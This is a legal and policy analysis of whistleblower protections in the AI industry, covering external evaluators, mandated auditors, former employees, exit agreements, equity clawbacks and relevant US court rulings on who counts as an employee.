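The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 (U.S. Congress, *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, 2026). The House took it up on 30 November under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The ayes won a voice vote, but Representative Glenn Grothman, who had moved the bill, objected that too few members were present (Bureaucracy Times, *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill*, 2026). The House then postponed the vote. It was considering an amended version (Newsroom America, *House Returns Monday to Vote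 on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills*, 2026), so if the House passed it, the Senate would still have to agree to the changes.

### Ending access for good reasons

Developers have many honest reasons to end an evaluator's access. The tests may be finished, the developer may be about to retire the model, or the evaluator may have handled secrets carelessly. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be fair grounds for ending access, but they worry that a company can use the same rules against a researcher who finds something inconvenient.

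Telling the two apart would be hard. The burden of proof in both the federal bill and SB 53 favours whistleblowers, but a court would still need evidence of why the access ended. A company that dismisses an engineer usually has appraisals and emails about her work, while one that lets a testing agreement lapse may have only an end date. The evaluator would also struggle to supply evidence, because she cannot see the developer's internal discussions about her.

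Gitau and colleagues suggest presuming retaliation if a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report. That might work for employees, but it suits short evaluations poorly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement. If a Transluce employee made a report during the pilot, its scheduled end would fall within 90 days and could be presumed retaliatory. A sensible presumption would apply only when a developer cuts access short. If the agreement ended on the agreed date, the evaluator would have to prove retaliation.

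The proposed "covered person" might also include far more people than evaluators. Business customers and software partners often try unreleased products under written agreements. Some of them may learn about real dangers, but most have ordinary commercial disputes with the developer that they could present as retaliation. Congress could limit the definition to people whose agreement gives them access in order to test, audit or research safety. That would cover the nonprofit evaluator and an academic with early access, but not a bank trying a new chatbot.

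Developers can also refuse to let evaluators in, so a cautious company may grant less voluntary access if ending it carries a risk of litigation. A law protecting employees would not stop developers from hiring, because they cannot build models without staff. Public promises slightly reduce the risk that companies will restrict evaluators' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. A legal duty to admit auditors would reduce the risk much more.

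### Could contracts do the job instead?

Recent agreements give some evaluators the right to publish, which no whistleblower bill offers. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Under the main terms, quoted by Dmytro Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The terms also let METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

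METR soon used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose which findings relied on redacted evidence.

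OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, announces the company's agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to defend for a false safety report, because the public keeps relying on the report in the meantime.

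The OpenAI projects are also short and fixed in scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same complaint but praises the choice of assessors.

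If the evaluator's nonprofit had METR's terms, it could announce that the developer's weapons report was wrong. The developer might redact some of the evidence, but readers would know that the redacted evidence existed. The announcement could work faster than a confidential letter to the Attorney General.

But the right to publish belongs to the nonprofit. If its managers softened the finding to keep their access, the evaluator would have no right under the agreement to publish her own version. If she went to a regulator, she would need a whistleblower law to protect her, mainly from her own employer.

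It is unclear whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms allow an assessor to give redacted evidence to a government, even if they permit the assessor to publish a redacted report. The federal trade-secret immunity would help an assessor who confidentially reports a suspected violation of the law, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Both companies could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that allows confidential reports to regulators. Even then, an assessor would rely on the developer to renew the agreement. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot refuse to let its examiners return.

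### Auditors whom the law requires

Mandatory audits prevent developers from refusing all outside evaluators, but they do not automatically protect the auditors. Under section 112 of the Great American AI Act draft, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office explains that these auditors would report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, and could refer violations to the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general. The auditors would also be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited.

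If the nonprofit were a licensed auditor, telling the government about the false weapons report would be part of its job, which is much better than depending on a contract. But the draft's protection against retaliation defines an employer by pay, as the Senate bill does. An auditor's employee could therefore sue the auditing organisation if it punished her, but she would probably have no claim against the developer. The developer could respond to a damaging audit by hiring a different licensed firm the next year.

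Illinois has the same gap in its whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Its whistleblower provisions follow California's model of covered employees, which does not suit an outside auditor's staff. The state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger, but the Institute for Law & AI describes that danger as one posed by the employer's own activities, and an auditor's employee would be reporting the client's activities.

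When a US public company changes its auditor, it must tell the SEC and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI audits would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace an auditor that had criticized it, and nobody would have to prove the developer's motive. The rule would not protect an individual auditor whom the developer wanted off the team. To protect her, the law would have to bar the developer from requesting her removal because of what she had reported.

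## Should people who have left the company be covered?

The engineer who left last month knows as much about the false weapons report as the staff engineer does, but her protection may depend on when she discloses it. Suppose she wrote to California's Attorney General before resigning, and the company found out after she left and told other developers not to hire her. She was an employee when she wrote but not when the company retaliated. If she first writes today, she will not be an employee when she writes or when the company retaliates, and a law that protects only "employees" may not help her at all.

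A company can still retaliate against a former employee, even though it can no longer dismiss her. It can give her a bad reference, blacklist her with the few other companies that do similar work, or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If it paid her partly in shares, it may also be able to cancel them or prevent her from selling them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. According to passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban was lifelong, and a former employee would break it even by admitting that it existed. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that it covered even criticism based on public facts. Anyone who refused to sign could lose vested equity, which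 they had already earned. Vox also reported that OpenAI threatened to exclude them from tender offers, the company-run sales where staff of a private company can sell their equity for cash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman apologised after the first Vox story. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Business Insider reported that a second Vox story cast doubt on this second claim by publishing company documents from April 2023 that he had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of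 them from the ban on criticism. A company statement quoted by Quartz made an exception for agreements in which OpenAI and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

Kokotajlo and twelve others signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June. They asked AI companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, and not to retaliate by "hindering any vested economic benefit". They also asked companies to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with their boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other processes had failed.

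Six of the eight former employees who signed gave their names. Only one of the five current employees did, and he worked at Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a law excluding former staff would leave out some of the people most willing to speak openly.

In a letter of 1 July, whistleblowers also urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from contacting it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the SEC might pay them. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had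 requested permission to talk to federal authorities. He introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act nine months later.

OpenAI changed its agreements under public pressure, without an order from a court or regulator. Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise did not change the law, so another developer could have offered departing staff OpenAI's original terms.

Later disputes show how a dismissal can harm someone after they leave the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whichever account is true, an accusation like that can make it harder to find another job. A law that protected her only until her last day would cover the dismissal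 but not anything the company said about her afterwards.

### How courts read "employee"

Many whistleblower laws protect an "employee" without specifying whether the word includes someone who has left. The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Robinson v. Shell Oil* (1997), which concerned Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. Shell had fired Charles Robinson, who then filed a discrimination charge with a federal agency. He alleged that Shell retaliated by giving him a bad reference.

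The Court ruled unanimously that he could sue. It looked for a time limit in the words beside "employee", in the law's definition of the term, and in its use elsewhere in the law, according to *Protection to “Infinity and Beyond”* (Giorgio, 2026), a law student's article that opposes covering former staff under a different statute. The Court found the word ambiguous and chose the reading that suited the law's purpose. If former employees had no protection, a company could deter complaints by threatening to ruin people's prospects after they left.

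Appeals courts have disagreed about how far this reasoning applies to the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the federal government. In *Potts* (2018), Debbi Potts had resigned from a career college and accepted money in return for a promise not to disparage it. The college sued her after she complained to its accreditor. The Tenth Circuit appeals court held that the Act "unambiguously excludes" retaliation that happens after someone has left a job, as quoted by the legal publisher JD Supra.

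The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Felten* (2021). David Felten, a doctor, had accused a Michigan hospital of paying kickbacks for patient referrals. According to the law firm Proskauer, he claimed that the hospital fired him and then maligned him, hurting his applications to other institutions.

Both cases depended on how to read the Act's ban on discharging, demoting, suspending, threatening, harassing or otherwise discriminating against an employee in the terms and conditions of employment. The hospital argued that this list covers only the treatment of current staff. According to Giorgio, the Sixth Circuit accepted that a company can only discharge, demote or suspend someone who still works there, but reasoned that it can also threaten or harass a former employee. The court also noted that the Act offers reinstatement, a remedy for people who have already lost their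 jobs. Judge Richard Griffin dissented because he thought it obvious that "employee" does not include a former one.

*Felten* gives the more sensible result, because under *Potts* a hospital can escape liability by waiting to retaliate until the doctor has left. But *Felten* conflicted with *Potts* and most district court rulings when it was decided, according to Bloomberg Law, and Giorgio still described the courts as divided in spring 2026.

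The U.S. Supreme Court has since made it riskier for a law not to mention former staff. In *Stanley v. City of Sanford, Florida* (2025), a retired firefighter, Karyn Stanley, used the Americans with Disabilities Act to challenge a cut to her health insurance. The relevant part of the Act protects someone who "can perform" the job that she "holds or desires". The Court held that these present-tense verbs exclude a retiree who neither has nor wants a job with the employer.

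*Stanley* did not overrule *Robinson*. The opinion repeats that "employee" can include former employees when the surrounding text doesn't limit it to the present. It also contrasts the clause Stanley relied on with the Act's ban on retaliation, which protects "any individual". A whistleblower law with that wording would avoid most of the argument over whether former employees are covered.

### What the engineer could claim

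SB 53 does not mention former employees, and California's courts do not have to follow federal rulings when they interpret that omission. If they reasoned similarly, the engineer would have a reasonable claim provided she reported before she left, because she would have been a covered employee when she wrote to the Attorney General. The law forbids a developer to retaliate against a covered employee "for disclosing" information and, unlike the False Claims Act, does not list punishments that mostly apply to current staff.

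An employee who first reported after leaving would have a much weaker claim than one who reported while still employed. SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for" certain safety work, and someone who has left is no longer responsible for any. Other parts of the text, as FindLaw prints it, also seem to be written for current employees. The permitted recipients of a report include "a person with authority over the covered employee", and developers must notify covered employees of their rights through workplace displays or annual letters.

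The company could also point out that California legislators mention former staff explicitly when they mean to cover them. Section 1050 of the Labor Code makes it a crime to use misrepresentation to stop a "former employee" from getting another job. That section may help the engineer if the company lies about her, but not if it gives a truthful account of her report to every developer that might hire her. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that Section 1102.5 also mentions whistleblowing "in any former employment", but that wording binds only her next employer.

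A judge who cared most about SB 53's purpose might still protect the engineer, but relying on that would be unwise. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood* (2025), California's Supreme Court read the definition of "employee" in the general whistleblower law strictly. Littler reports that the court denied protection to an elected city treasurer, even though elected officials may receive a salary like other staff.

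The federal bill would resolve most of these problems. The US Senate text explicitly includes former employees and forbids discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which counters the argument that succeeded in *Potts*. It also explicitly forbids blacklisting. The engineer would be covered whether she reported before or after she left.

The bill defines an employer as someone who "pays" a covered individual. After *Stanley*, a company might argue that this definition excludes it because it no longer pays the former employee. The argument should fail, because it would make the words "former employee" almost useless, but Congress could prevent it by writing "pays or has paid".

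The deadline is a bigger problem. The bill allows up to six years to file a lawsuit, but the engineer must first complain to the Secretary of Labor under the procedure in aviation law, which normally allows 90 days. Unlike someone who is fired, a former employee whose old manager warns off a new employer may not find out for a year. She could argue that the 90 days should start on the day she found out, and Congress could prevent that dispute by writing the rule into the bill.

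### Stopping companies from imposing silence

The federal bill's ban on contractual waivers, which Bullock and Arnold think "clearly resolves" the problem of nondisclosure agreements, applies only to reports that the bill protects. A former employee who had signed an agreement like OpenAI's could still write to a regulator. If she criticised the company in a newspaper, the bill would not stop the company from enforcing the agreement, because it gives her no right to speak to the press.

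Even for protected reports, the bill helps only someone who is willing to challenge the contract. It does not ban companies from putting unenforceable promises of silence in their exit papers, so a departing engineer may believe such a promise is binding and never call a lawyer. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes, which found that such agreements discourage reporting because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

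The SEC's Rule 21F-17 deals with this by forbidding any action to impede an individual from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The SEC can punish a company for the wording of an agreement, even if nobody was silenced and no whistleblower sued. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. That case, against J.P. Morgan Securities, concerned agreements with clients, so the rule reaches beyond current employees. But the rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. The engineer could use it if the false weapons report misled investors, but not merely because the model was dangerous.

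Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill, making it illegal to impose or maintain an agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports. An agency would need to enforce the rule, because a person who believes she must stay silent is unlikely to file a complaint. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine companies for retaliation, and Congress could extend that power to agreements that break this rule.

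SB 53 already goes further than the federal bill on this point. A developer may not "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, so signing such a contract is itself a violation. This should cover exit papers that an engineer signs on her last day, but if the company sent them a week later, it could argue that she was no longer an employee. Adding "or former covered employee" would cover those papers too.

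### Equity

Equity gives a developer power over former staff for as long as they hold it. According to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who leaves after several years may have most of her savings in shares she cannot freely sell, in a company she can no longer influence.

The federal bill does not mention equity. Its ban on discrimination in "post-employment" terms probably prohibits a company from cancelling a former employee's vested shares because of a report, but it is less certain that the employee would be compensated for the loss. Gitau and colleagues note that courts often treat the value of equity as speculative, and that *Shah v. Skillz* held that stock options are not wages. A company would certainly cite that ruling, though it does not decide what "back pay"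 means in a new federal statute.

Their solution is to state that double back pay includes equity. This would help a dismissed employee more clearly than someone who had already left. The engineer resigned, so the company owes her no back salary to double. Her losses are the cancelled shares and any job she missed because of blacklisting. Unless a court treated the shares as back pay, she would have to recover both as ordinary damages, which the bill does not double.

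Sayidali and colleagues suggest naming equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. This suits former staff better because it would make taking their shares illegal, whatever value a court later put on them. But it may not cover a less direct threat in OpenAI's exit papers, which was exclusion from tender offers. A former engineer who is excluded keeps her shares but may be unable to sell them for years. The law should therefore forbid companies from cancelling equity, withholding it or restricting its sale because of a protected disclosure. She would still have to prove that the company excluded her because of her disclosure, which would be easier if it had let other former employees sell.

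### Grudges, old information and new employers

People who leave a company unhappily may want revenge. Bullock and Arnold acknowledge that an overly broad law could let "disgruntled employees" steal secrets and give them to competitors. But a resentful engineer can still be right that a safety report is false, and whistleblower laws generally protect disclosures based on a reasonable belief, whatever the motive. A former employee also has less to gain from a weak claim than a current one who fears dismissal and hopes that reporting will make her harder to fire. The former employee might use such a claim as leverage in a dispute over severance or shares, but she would still have to link the company's action to her disclosure.

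Her information will also go out of date. Someone who left three years ago probably knows little about a developer's current models, though she may still know that an old report was false. Requiring a reasonable belief would make the engineer explain why what she saw then still matters. This works better than a fixed cut-off after leaving, which would treat both kinds of knowledge alike.

The federal bill makes it unnecessarily hard for former employees who report danger to get protection. It protects these reports only if the company failed to respond appropriately, and a former employee cannot see what the company did after she left. If she knew that it had ignored the weapons results up to her last day, her belief that it had failed to respond might be reasonable for a month or two. After that, the company could claim that she should have assumed it had fixed the problem. This is a better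 reason to delete the requirement than the complaint that it is vague.

More evidence supports the fear that former staff will help a competitor. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade secret lawsuits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees. But Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI staff.

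Covering former employees would not protect the conduct OpenAI alleges, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists a competitor among the permitted recipients of a disclosure. The engineer would also have to be careful with documents, because the federal trade-secret immunity does not clearly excuse copying files before she leaves. Her safest course would be to describe the hidden test results to the Attorney General and say where the company keeps them.

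The federal bill has an ambiguous phrase that could help a competitor. It protects a report to a supervisor "at the employer of the covered individual". If an engineer has left to join a competing developer, that could mean her new boss. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover handing over trade secrets, but her old company might have to argue in court that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress could remove the ambiguity by protecting internal reports only when they are made to the company whose conduct they concern.
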